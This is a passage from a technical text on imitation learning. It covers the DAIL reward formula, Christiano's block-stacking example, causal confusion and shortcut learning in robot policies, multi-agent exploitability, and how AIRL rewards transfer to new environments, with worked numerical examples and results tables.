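Researchers derived the reward formulas compared so far from theory, by picking a divergence and working out the reward that minimises it. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model search for a better formula. They presented the resulting method, DAIL, at the ICLR conference in 2026.

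The search started with the four formulas in the table above. In each round, the program picked pairs of formulas and gave their code and scores to the language model, GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote a new formula meant to combine the strengths of both. To score each new formula, Chirra and colleagues used it to train a full imitation learner on SpaceInvaders, a simplified arcade game from the MinAtar collection. They then measured the Wasserstein distance between the learner's behaviour and the demonstrations, which reflects how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. This score doesn't use the game's true reward, so the search relied only on information that an imitation learner would have. The search tested 200 formulas in three hours.

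The winner, with $h$ as before, was

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-h}}\cdot\big(\tanh(h)+1\big) = \frac{p^3}{p^2+(1-p)^2}$$

DAIL's reward always lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.001 at $p = 0.1$, 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.89 at $p = 0.9$. Chirra and colleagues think it works because it gives almost nothing for poor behaviour. State-action pairs typical of a random policy had values of $h$ around −2. GAIL's formula gives such a pair a reward of 0.127, which is 18 per cent of what it gives a perfectly matched one. DAIL's gives 0.002, less than 1 per cent of its reward for a perfectly matched pair.

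On SpaceInvaders, DAIL reduced the distance to the demonstrations by 20 per cent compared with GAIL. On tasks not used in the search, it clearly beat all four starting formulas on two other MinAtar games and had the best average score across five simulated robot tasks. On the robot tasks, though, AIRL's formula had a slightly higher median and won on Reacher. An evolutionary search with the same budget of 200 trials but no language model found a formula that did worse than DAIL on six of the eight tasks.

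Chirra and colleagues also compared DAIL with cloning on four of the robot tasks, using 10 thinned demonstrations. Cloning scored between 0.04 and 0.23, where 1 is the demonstrator's level, and DAIL scored between 0.88 and 1.72. IQ-Learn, which needs no discriminator, did worse than cloning on all four. With so few demonstrations, a non-adversarial method would have been a poor place to start on these tasks.

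DAIL's advantage over GAIL depends on how the discriminator is regularised, however. These are the average scores on the three MinAtar games:

| Regularisation | DAIL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Chirra and colleagues found that GAIL without any regularisation performed as well as DAIL with the gradient penalty they used in their main comparisons. Spectral normalisation was by far the worst choice for GAIL in their study, although it was the best choice in Orsini and colleagues' study. The two studies used different tasks and reinforcement learning algorithms, so a setting that works best on one benchmark is only a starting point for another.

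DAIL also brings back survival bias because its reward is never negative. In the courier example without absorbing states, the looping trainee would earn 1.01 and the courier 0.78. Chirra and colleagues avoided this problem in the robot tasks by fixing the length of episodes. They let the MinAtar games vary in length because fixing it made performance much worse, and they suggest that AIRL's formula did badly on those games because its mostly negative rewards encouraged ending episodes early. The sign of DAIL's reward may therefore explain some of its lead over AIRL on MinAtar, but not its lead over GAIL, whose reward is also always positive.

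DAIL's formula doesn't correspond to any valid divergence in the usual family, so it lacks the theoretical guarantees of the older methods. Its demonstrations all came from trained policies, so it's unclear how well it would work with a person's pauses and changes of style.

In some newer work, a high score on a single task is not enough. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) reviews methods that train animated characters and robots on large collections of recorded movement. It reports that adversarial training gives smooth transitions between behaviours, but that the resulting policies often use only some of the recorded skills, a limitation that average reward on a task like Hopper would not reveal.

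*KlaskTron-IL* (2026) is an imitation learning benchmark built around a two-player physical game, with curated demonstrations and open hardware that costs less than $2,500. "Adversarial" in its full title refers to the opposing player, not to a discriminator. In the older benchmarks, a learner reaches unfamiliar states through its own mistakes, but here the opponent can also push it into them.

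## When the closest copy is not the intended behaviour

Matching the demonstrator more closely may not give a better result when the learner cannot do what the demonstrator does, when it responds to the wrong feature of the situation, or when the recordings leave out states that matter. Earlier sections mostly assumed that a closer match was better.

### A robot that cannot keep up

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a simple example of the first problem in *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital. A person teaches a robot to stack blocks. In 95 per cent of trials the person stacks them in about 3 seconds, and in the other 5 per cent the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also fail in nearly the same way as the person.

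Each trial ends in a fast stack, a slow stack or a collapse. The person's trials end in a collapse 5% of the time, so if the robot's always do, the KL divergence from the robot to the person (with the robot's distribution first) is $\ln(1/0.05)$, or about 3.0. If the robot always stacks slowly, which the person never does, the divergence is infinite.

For the JS divergence, the average of the person and the robot that always fails gives a fast stack a probability of 0.475 and a collapse 0.525:

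$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[0.95\ln\tfrac{0.95}{0.475} + 0.05\ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.525}\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{0.525} \approx 0.59$$

A robot that always stacks slowly shares no outcomes with the person, so it gets the maximum, 0.69. By both measures, the robot that never builds anything is the better copy.

Other imitation objectives lead to the same result. In behavioural cloning, the log loss is infinite for every policy, because the recordings contain fast stacks that the robot cannot produce. If we keep the loss finite by giving every policy the same tiny probability of a fast stack, the robot can lower its loss only by making the recorded collapses more likely, so the loss is lowest when it always fails. In GAIL, the best discriminator gives a slow stack zero reward, because only the robot produces one, and gives a collapse a positive reward.

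The ranking reverses if we compare only whether the blocks end up stacked:

| Robot's policy | KL, three outcomes | JS, three outcomes | KL, stacked or not | JS, stacked or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 3.00 | 0.59 | 3.00 | 0.59 |
| Always stacks slowly | Infinite | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Stacks slowly 95%, fails 5% | Infinite | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving time out of the comparison assumes that the person wanted the blocks stacked and didn't mind how long it took. This assumption about intent doesn't come from the recordings, and it would be wrong if, for example, a conveyor belt carried the blocks away after 5 seconds.

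The simpler comparison doesn't fully capture intent either. A robot scores best by knocking over one pile in twenty, because the person did. To treat the collapses as mistakes, we need a model of human error, which a later section discusses.

Engineers make similar decisions about real robots. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to correct a large robot-control model, using recordings of human operators taking over when the robot went wrong. The operators moved slowly near the target, which Guo and colleagues attributed to the remote controls rather than the task. They therefore kept the operators' path but used the robot's pace. In a simulated thermal-pad placement task, the robot succeeded 95 per cent of the time with this adjustment and 77.5 per cent without it.

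More recordings would not help the block-stacking robot, because they would only let it estimate the 95 and 5 per cent more exactly. Practice would help only if it made the robot faster. Christiano concluded that it is sensible to fall back on maximisation. The robot could infer a reward from the outcomes and pursue it, or maximise a human rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour.

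### Meeting the learner halfway

Christiano also proposes changing the demonstrations. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, also on Arbital, he applies Abbeel and Ng's algorithm to an imaginary video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star but the learner cannot. The algorithm may then choose a reward for collecting stars, because this distinguishes the human's play from the learner's. A learner trained on this reward may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by other means.

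Christiano suggests the player should find out what gives them away and then try to score as highly as possible without it. In this case, the player would stop collecting stars. The algorithm would then look for a new difference, and the player would adapt again. In the block example, the person would slow down to 10 seconds, and the robot could then match the demonstrations exactly.

This is harder when people and machines move in very different ways. Christiano suggests giving the person software that carries out commands such as "move to point X", so that a machine could make the recorded movements. He notes that researchers already do something similar informally when they choose tasks their systems can perform in ways those systems can imitate.

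This proposal relies on the demonstrator to preserve the intent by judging which habits to give up. A player who stops collecting stars has decided that the stars are only a way to score points. If collecting stars were the reason for playing, the adapted demonstrations would be useless, even though they would be easy to copy.

### The light on the dashboard

A learner capable of the right behaviour can still learn it from the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive from images that show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives the car, the light stays off because nobody has braked, so it never brakes. A network trained on images without the dashboard has to rely on the road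 and drives well.

Suppose a recording contains 1,000 frames and five stops, each lasting 30 frames, and the brake light lags the pedal by one frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong on the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it. These 10 errors leave it 99 per cent accurate. A network that responds to pedestrians and red traffic lights but is wrong on 3 per cent of frames scores lower, even though it would stop the car and the rule never would, because the brake light comes on only after the pedal is pressed.

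Unlike compounding error, this failure occurs even in the demonstrator's own states, because the braking rule fails on exactly the frames where the driver makes a decision. Testing the rule on held-out recordings would not reveal this, because the light follows the pedal in those recordings too.

De Haan and colleagues gave some learners the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input in MountainCar (in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill), the simulated robot Hopper and three Atari games. In the Atari games, the action appeared as a small number on the screen. Learners without the extra input approached the demonstrator's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while learners with it needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, learners with the extra input had a lower loss on held-out recordings but scored worse in the game.

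They found the same pattern in earlier results by Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in a realistic video game. One version could see where the car had recently been:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

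The collision figures vary a lot between runs, so they would be weak evidence alone, but all three driving measures support the same conclusion.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the habit of repeating the previous action the copycat problem and describes it as a widespread form of causal confusion. People rarely change what they are doing from one moment to the next, so repeating the last action is usually a good prediction. The learner can infer that action even without a dashboard light, because two successive camera images can reveal how the car has just moved. In a related fault called inertia, a network given the car's speed may learn that a stopped car stays stopped.

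A wrong cue can also come from how someone arranged the demonstrations. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to make coffee from recordings in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which fails when somebody moves the bowl.

### Testing which cues matter

De Haan and colleagues' remedy starts by splitting the observation into $n$ separate factors, which gives $2^n$ possible sets of causes. They trained one network on randomly chosen sets, hiding the other factors each time, so that it could act on any set. They then had to find the correct set.

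Their first method was to run the policies in the environment and see which earned the most reward. Pong had 30 factors and so about a billion possible sets, far too many to test one by one, so they estimated how much each factor contributed to the reward. On MountainCar and Hopper, this closed most of the gap within tens of episodes. But the method uses the task's total reward, which an imitation learner usually doesn't have.

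Their second method was to ask the demonstrator what to do in the states where the candidate policies disagreed most. This also worked on MountainCar and Hopper, with far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to earn similar rewards. It didn't work on the Atari games, probably because policies that agree more with the demonstrator don't always score higher.

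DAgger helps because the demonstrator labels the state "brake" when the learner rolls towards a pedestrian with the brake light off, and enough such labels make the light a poor predictor of braking. GAIL can help too, because its discriminator is trained on what happens when the learner fails to brake. In de Haan and colleagues' tests, GAIL did well on Hopper after about 1,500 episodes but never rose above chance on the Atari games.

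The demonstrator's gaze can also indicate which cues matter. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where the demonstrator looked to discourage the learner from relying on irrelevant parts of the image. The learner needs no practice in the environment, but somebody has to track the demonstrator's eyes.

### When the demonstrator knows more

In the dashboard example, the learner can see the pedestrian and only has to pay attention to them. Sometimes the real cause is missing from the learner's observations.

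Suppose the widened bridge usually takes 10 minutes to cross, but on three mornings out of ten it lifts for a ship and the trip takes 40 minutes. The river road always takes 16 minutes. The courier can hear the ship's horn from the depot and takes the river road only when it sounds, averaging 11.8 minutes. The trainee is deaf and the recordings have no sound, so the trainee sees only that the courier takes the bridge 70 per cent of the time.

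A trainee who copies those proportions at random averages 18.1 minutes, while one who always takes the river road averages 16. So the river road is the best choice for someone who can't hear the horn, even though the courier takes it on only three mornings out of ten. The most accurate copy of the courier is slower than this, and recording more mornings doesn't change that.

Christiano regarded such extra information as a minor difficulty because the learner can still use its own sensors to predict what the human would do. That is true while the human is in control. But suppose the courier moves into the left lane before the junction whenever the horn has sounded. The lane then predicts the road perfectly in the recordings, although when the trainee drives, the lane is the trainee's own choice and carries no information about ships. A trainee who has learned "left lane, then river road" treats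 that choice as evidence that the horn has sounded.

Causal imitation learning is designed to prevent this mistake. Its methods use a model of what influences what to find a set of observed variables that the learner can safely rely on, called an adjustment set. Here, that set would leave out the lane. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes earlier versions of cloning and GAIL that use adjustment sets. The cloning version still performs poorly in long tasks, and the GAIL version performs poorly when there are many variables. The paper's approach combines adjustment sets with methods such as IQ-Learn, which can reuse old data.

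Even with the lane left out, the trainee still doesn't know about the ship. Asking the courier for more advice may not help much either, because the answers will depend on the horn. The trainee needs to hear the horn or to have a different objective, such as minimising average travel time. Christiano's idea of meeting the learner halfway would also work here, because a courier who wore earplugs while demonstrating would have a reason to take the river road every morning.

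### Whether larger models avoid the wrong cue

Recent robot-control models combine a pretrained vision-language model with a component that outputs movements, and they take written instructions from a person. If each task is always recorded from its own camera position, the model can identify the task from that position alone, so it may not learn to follow the instruction.

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025), Xing, Luo and colleagues tested three models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a dataset of over a million robot episodes. In one simulated scene, they told the models to put a spoon on a towel, but all three reached for a can of Coke. The researchers blame the structure of the dataset, which combines many separate collections whose tasks, cameras and backgrounds overlap very little.

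For two collections that share neither tasks nor viewpoints, they derived a measure of how strongly task and viewpoint are linked:

$$\bar I = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

Here $C$ is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two collections, measured in bits of entropy. With one task and one viewpoint in each, $C = 0$ and the link is complete, at 1. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, $C = 8$ and the link falls to 0.33. But the viewpoint still reveals which collection a recording comes from, and so which four tasks are possible, and only overlap between the collections can prevent this.

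Their experiment with a real robot arm supports this. They fine-tuned the robot-control model π0 on one task filmed from one position and another task filmed from a second position. When they swapped the positions, the model succeeded only 20 per cent of the time and often did the wrong task. After they added recordings of a third task filmed from both positions, the model stopped doing the wrong task and its success rate rose to 75 per cent. In a separate simulated test with another model, giving each of ten tasks its own viewpoint reduced success to zero, even though the data contained more viewpoints than before.

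Adding more demonstrations of the same kind does little to make a policy rely on evidence relevant to the task. *PerturBot* (2026) reports that going from 125 to 1,000 demonstrations raised the success rate of π0.5, the successor to π0, by 18 percentage points, but raised its score for relying on such evidence by only 0.04. With the paper's perturbation-based training method, the same increase in data raised success by 48 percentage points and the reliance score by 0.30.

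Model size doesn't predict which models take the shortcut of choosing a task from the camera position instead of the instruction. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several models on two tasks filmed from very different positions, then swapped the positions. The table shows how often each model attempted the task that matched the camera position and how often it completed the task in the instruction. "Scrubbed" refers to their remedy.

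| Model | Followed camera | Succeeded | Followed camera, scrubbed | Succeeded, scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% | 10% | 0% | 73% |
| π0 | 99% | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 0% | 28% | 28% |

SmolVLA is by far the smallest of the three. It never followed the camera position, but it rarely completed the task either. Replacing its vision-language component with others, including one that scores higher on general benchmarks, usually made it worse. So shortcuts depend on the choice of pretrained model as well as the data.

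The remedy, task scrubbing, trains a classifier to identify the task from the model's processed images, while training the image-processing layers to make the classifier fail. This keeps changing the visual signs of the task, so the written instruction becomes a more reliable guide than the images. For π0.5, scrubbing worked in only two of three training runs and lowered success on the original camera positions from 66 to 45 per cent. Gerigk and colleagues tested it with only two tasks at a time, and it requires a task label for each recording.

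Having a model reason in words doesn't necessarily help. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained five vision-language models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, to watch videos of traffic accidents and decide whether to stop, slow down or keep going. Some versions first had to explain how the accident could have been avoided. This mostly made them more cautious. One 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 22 to 46 per cent in cases that called for stopping, but fell from 59 to 45 per cent in cases that called for keeping going. Hiding the object that caused the accident changed the models' decisions about as often as hiding an irrelevant one, whereas people changed their decisions only when the cause was hidden.

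These models are small by current standards. Guo and colleagues also tested OpenAI's much larger GPT-6 Astra on simulated tasks with altered camera positions and starting states, chosen because π0.5 did badly on them. Before receiving any corrections, it put a mug in a microwave in 94.8 per cent of attempts. But it worked from prompts and had not been fine-tuned on the robot demonstrations, so the result doesn't show whether a model of that size would learn shortcuts from them.

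### Memory, and a shortcut that data cannot remove

The evidence on copying from history has become more mixed. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to enter a fixed seven-digit password on buttons that changed places in every episode. To know which digit came next, it had to remember how many it had already pressed. A policy that received past images succeeded 56 per cent of the time.

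Mark and colleagues then trained the policy to predict the number of presses as well, which was information it needed for the task. Its predictions improved on new recordings of the demonstrator, but on the robot's own attempts their accuracy fell from 86 to 18 per cent, and the policy's success rate fell to 19 per cent. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and near-perfect demonstrations cover very few of them. A robot that misses a button and tries again has a history unlike any in the recordings. Mark and colleagues did better by giving the policy only a few key images, such as one from each button press, which look much the same however many attempts the robot makes.

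Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, found that simply adding more history is less harmful than earlier work had suggested. They trained nearly 200 policies across different tasks, amounts of data and network designs. Long histories hurt performance on some tasks when data were scarce, but less so as the amount of data grew. One common network design failed badly in many cases, which may explain some of the earlier pessimism. The researchers also note that nobody has rigorously established how far causal confusion explains such failures in diffusion policies.

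Whether more data help therefore depends on what the extra recordings contain. If they show the driver changing actions for a visible reason, a policy that repeats the last action will fail to match them at those moments. But if the cue and the cause always occur together, a learner cannot tell which one the driver is responding to, however many recordings it has.

Guo and colleagues describe a case in which no amount of data removes the shortcut. Their small network learns a correction, the operator's action minus the action the large model proposed. If the network also receives the proposed action as an input, it can subtract the proposal exactly, and it then has to learn the operator's complete action. They prove that this is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, so the small network gains nothing from the large model's abilities.

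On the thermal-pad task, the large model succeeded 57.5 per cent of the time by itself. Adding a correction network that received the proposed action lowered the rate to 40 per cent. Giving that network only the size of the proposed movement instead raised the rate to the 95 per cent mentioned earlier. Guo and colleagues call this causal confusion, but it differs from the dashboard case. A large enough network with enough corrections could still learn the whole task, and their theorem doesn't rule that out, but the small network has to learn it from a few corrections. As with covering the dashboard, the remedy is to withhold the misleading information.

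### States the demonstrator never had to visit

Recordings can also accurately capture everything that happened but omit what the demonstrator would have done if someone else had behaved differently. This matters most when other people can respond to the learner.

Suppose the courier shares a loading bay at the clinic with a rival driver. Every morning the courier unloads first and the rival waits 4 minutes, because the courier would never back down. If both tried to enter, they would block each other for 10 minutes. The rival never tries, so no recording shows the courier standing firm.

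The trainee copies every recorded morning perfectly, but it has no example of how to respond to a challenge and would back down. While the rival keeps waiting, the trainee's occupancy measure is identical to the courier's. Once the rival discovers the difference, it can go first and save 4 minutes every morning. With a discount factor of 0.99 per morning, the rival's discounted savings total 400 minutes.

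Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, study this problem for demonstrators in a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can do better by changing only their own policy. They measure the exploitability of a set of learned policies as the most that any one player could gain by changing policy. Adapting a result by Tang and colleagues, they show that this gain can grow in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$ even when the learners match the demonstrators' occupancy measure exactly. The largest possible gain for any set of policies grows at the same rate, so a perfect match on the recorded states may provide almost no protection against exploitation.

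This cannot happen to a single agent, because no other agent can change which states come up. With several agents, an exact match is safe if the demonstrators visit every state, because it then reproduces their policies everywhere and no agent can gain by deviating.

Learners that match only how often each state occurs, and ignore the actions, can fail even when every state is covered. Bergerault and colleagues constructed a cooperative game in which two joint policies visit all three states equally often. The demonstrators' policy earns an average of 2/3 per step, while the learners' policy loses 1.

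They also identify a case in which ordinary cloning is safe. A dominant strategy is one that is best for a player whatever the others do. If every demonstrator follows one, the most that any player can gain by deviating from the learned policies is at most

$$\frac{2n\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of players and $\epsilon$ is the cloning error on the demonstrators' states. Gaps in the recordings matter less here because a player's best strategy doesn't depend on what the others would do. The rival's waiting is not dominant, since it pays only against someone who won't back down.

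The bound is useful only when the error is small or future rewards are heavily discounted. With two players, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is 4 and the largest possible gain is 20. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 400, which is uninformative because the gain cannot exceed 200.

More recordings of orderly mornings wouldn't help the trainee, and practice against a rival who always waits wouldn't either, since that rival never pulls in first. Bergerault and colleagues suggest adding demonstrations of worse play, drawing on work that uses recordings of one player departing from the equilibrium. The trainee could also ask the courier what to do if the rival pulls in first. A different objective could help if the trainee knew what each driver wanted and could work out a response that makes pulling in unprofitable. That requires the drivers' reward functions, which aren't in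 the recordings.

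## Inferring a reward that survives a change of environment

Inverse reinforcement learning aims to infer a reward function that a learner can optimise again in environments where the old behaviour no longer works. For example, a trainee who knew that the courier wanted to save time could have switched roads on the day the town widened the bridge.

GAIL also trains its policy on a learned reward, but that reward is little use for training in a new environment. It comes from the discriminator, which outputs 0.5 for every state and action once training succeeds, so the reward is the same everywhere. If episodes have a fixed length, every policy earns the same total, and a new robot trained on this reward would learn nothing. A discriminator from earlier in training isn't much better, because it rewards whatever the learner was then doing too rarely compared with the expert, and that changes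 from one update to the next.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Many reward functions fit any given behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list three sources of ambiguity. First, a constant reward, such as the zero reward described earlier, fits any behaviour. Second, multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the behaviour it favours, so a courier who values each minute at £2 drives the same way as one who values it at £1. Third, two quite different rewards may both fit because they favour the same behaviour in the recorded situation.

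Potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999, produces a whole family of such rewards. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, its potential, and define

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The learner receives a payment on entering a state with high potential and gives it back on leaving. Over a whole run everything but the starting potential cancels, as with the $V$ terms in the reward taken from a cloned policy, so the best policy is the same under both rewards.

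Suppose a robot starts in a hall with two doors. Door A leads to a room with a charger and door B to an empty room. After one step in either room, the robot returns to the hall. The true reward is 1 for each step in the charging room and 0 elsewhere, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Give the charging room a potential of 1 and the other two states a potential of 0:

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
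| Hall, take door A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| Charging room, return | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Hall, take door B | 0 | 0 |
| Empty room, return | 0 | 0 |

One reward is for being at the charger and the other is for using door A. Under either reward, a trip through door A is worth 0.9 and a trip through door B is worth 0, so we cannot distinguish the two rewards using any recording made in this building.

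Now someone swaps the rooms behind the doors. A learner with the true reward switches to door B, but one that has stored "0.9 for door A" keeps walking into the empty room and never reaches the charger.

The mistake is to store the shaping reward as a reward for a state and an action, which builds in the old destination. The formula itself uses the state the robot actually reaches, so recomputing it after the swap would move the 0.9 to door B.

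### How AIRL separates reward from shaping

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restricts the form of the discriminator. Its estimate of the probability that a step came from the demonstrator is

$$p(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

The program can compute $\pi(a \mid s)$, the learner's own probability of taking the action, so it inserts that value and trains only $f$. At the end of training, $p$ is 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL. This means $e^{f}$ equals $\pi(a \mid s)$, which matches the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E(a \mid s)$, so $f = \ln \pi_E(a \mid s)$.

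For the courier who takes the river road on three mornings out of four, $f$ is −0.29 for the river road and −1.39 for the bridge. The difference of 1.10 matches the value that maximum causal entropy gave earlier, so $f$ keeps the information that GAIL's discriminator loses.

The learner's training reward is $\ln p - \ln(1-p)$, the AIRL formula from the benchmark comparisons. Substituting for $p$ gives $f(s,a) - \ln \pi(a \mid s)$, the learned reward plus a bonus for unpredictable behaviour.

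This is still not enough for transfer. The function $f$ is the demonstrator's advantage, meaning the value of an action minus the value of the state it starts from, and both values depend on the training environment. Using $f$ as a reward would be like rewarding the robot for door A. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,v(s') - v(s)$$

Here $g$ is the reward to keep, and $v$ is a shaping term to discard afterwards. $g$ depends only on the current state, and the robot is in the hall whichever door it takes, so $g$ can't reward choosing door A. The preference has to appear as a higher reward in the charging room.

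The proof that this works is short. Suppose the environment is deterministic and the true reward $r$ depends only on the state. The advantage is then $r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, where $V$ is the value of a state. If training has made $f$ equal to this for every possible move, rearranging gives

$$g(s) - v(s) - r(s) + V(s) = \gamma\,[V(s') - v(s')]$$

The left side depends only on the current state $s$, and the right side only on the next state, so $V - v$ must be the same for all the states that can follow $s$. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. If all states are linked, $V - v$ is the same everywhere, and $g$ is the true reward plus a constant.

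They call this linking requirement the decomposability condition, and the two-door building fails it. The hall leads to both rooms, but no state leads to both the hall and a room. AIRL could therefore add 10 to $g$ in the hall and subtract 9 in each room. With discounting, the 8.1 points lost in a room exactly offset the 8.1 gained on returning to the hall, so the reward still fits the demonstrations perfectly. But in a new building where the robot can also wait in the hall, it would collect 10 points a step by waiting and never visit the charger. If waiting had been possible during the demonstrations, all three states would have been linked, and the demonstrator's choices would have ruled this reward out.

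Fu and colleagues also proved, conversely, that when the true reward depends only on the state, any learned reward that gives the right behaviour under all dynamics must also depend only on the state.

How a modeller defines the states affects how useful this guarantee is, because it covers changes in where actions lead but not changes in a state's reward. Suppose "on the bridge" is a single state with a reward of −20, for the 20 minutes it takes to cross. If the bridge is widened and crossing becomes faster, that reward is wrong. If the model instead advances minute by minute, with a reward of −1 for each minute before reaching the clinic, widening the bridge only reduces the number of steps, and maximising the same reward still selects the best road.

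### A moved wall and a damaged ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states and four actions, where the demonstrator received a reward of 1 for any action taken in one particular state. When the learned reward could depend only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. When it could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped version of the true reward. They then changed the transition probabilities and computed the best policy for each learned reward. The state-only reward produced optimal behaviour, while the other produced behaviour only slightly better than random.

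The second test was a simple maze. In the demonstrations, a wall forced the agent to go round the left side to reach the goal, and in the new maze it had to go round the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The policy GAIL learned scored −29.9. GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method that evaluates whole trajectories, scored −40.2 with a reward that could depend on the action and −41.8 with a state-only reward.

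In the third test, the demonstrator was a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs, so that it needed a different gait. The scores are averages over five runs:

| Method | Score on the damaged ant |
|---|---|
| GAIL's policy, unchanged | −58.8 |
| GAN-GCL, reward can depend on the action | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −43.4 |
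| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |

With AIRL's state-only reward, the ant learned to turn towards its goal and crawl with its hind legs, a movement absent from the demonstrations. None of the other imitation methods, including AIRL with an action-dependent reward, got it to move forward.

This is good evidence that the reward transferred, but the ant scored only about 41 per cent of what the same reinforcement learning algorithm achieved with the true reward. Some of the shortfall may come from errors in the learned reward, and some from the difficulty of training on it. Fu and colleagues note that a reward learned this way tends to fit the latest version of the learner and lose the signal it gave to earlier versions. To reduce this, they also trained the discriminator on behaviour from the previous 20 rounds.

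Restricting the reward to a function of the state can also worsen imitation when the environment stays the same. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with an action-dependent reward and 892 with a state-only one, while the demonstrator scored 1,811. This may be partly because the usual reward for that task includes a penalty for large motor commands, which a function of the state alone cannot express.

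### Disputes over the conditions

Other researchers who used AIRL as a baseline often found that its rewards transferred poorly. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attributes this partly to the decomposability condition and partly to the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm.

Their counterexample to the condition has three states. Two are traps that the agent never leaves, and from the third it moves to any of the three with equal probability. All the states are linked, yet giving them potentials of 0, 1 and 2, with 1 for the state that isn't a trap, makes each potential equal to the average potential of the states that follow. Their replacement condition rules this out:

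$$\operatorname{rank}(P - I) = |\mathcal{S}| - 1$$

Here $P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the demonstrator's policy, $I$ is the identity matrix and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. The condition holds when constant functions are the only potentials whose value in each state equals their average value over the next state.

Nobody can check this condition directly when the dynamics are unknown. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it nearly always holds in large environments. They prove that if $P$ is filled in at random, the probability of meeting the condition approaches 1 as the number of states grows. They also extend the argument to environments with a few known obstacles.

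The rank condition also has a gap. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a two-state example in which, whatever the agent does, the next state is state 0 with probability 0.75 and state 1 with probability 0.25. The agent's behaviour therefore reveals nothing about what it wants, and a reward for being in state 1 fits as well as a penalty for being there. Yet this environment meets both the rank condition and the decomposability condition.

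Both conditions concern which states follow which, but the evidence about a reward comes from whether different actions lead to different states. The proof for AIRL given above avoids this problem by assuming a deterministic environment, where a state can have two successors only if two actions lead to them. Fu and colleagues also state a more general theorem without that assumption, but the two-state example contradicts the theorem.

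Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that AIRL learned to imitate faster and better on four simulated control tasks with the off-policy algorithm SAC (soft actor-critic) than with PPO. But the rewards AIRL learned with SAC transferred badly, so the researchers recommend using PPO while learning the reward, then SAC to train a new policy on that reward in the new environment.

They tested this on three changes of maze and two changes to the ant, one of which doubled the length of its legs. The combination did well in all five cases and came close to SAC trained on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC did poorly whichever algorithm they used afterwards, even though SAC was the better imitator.

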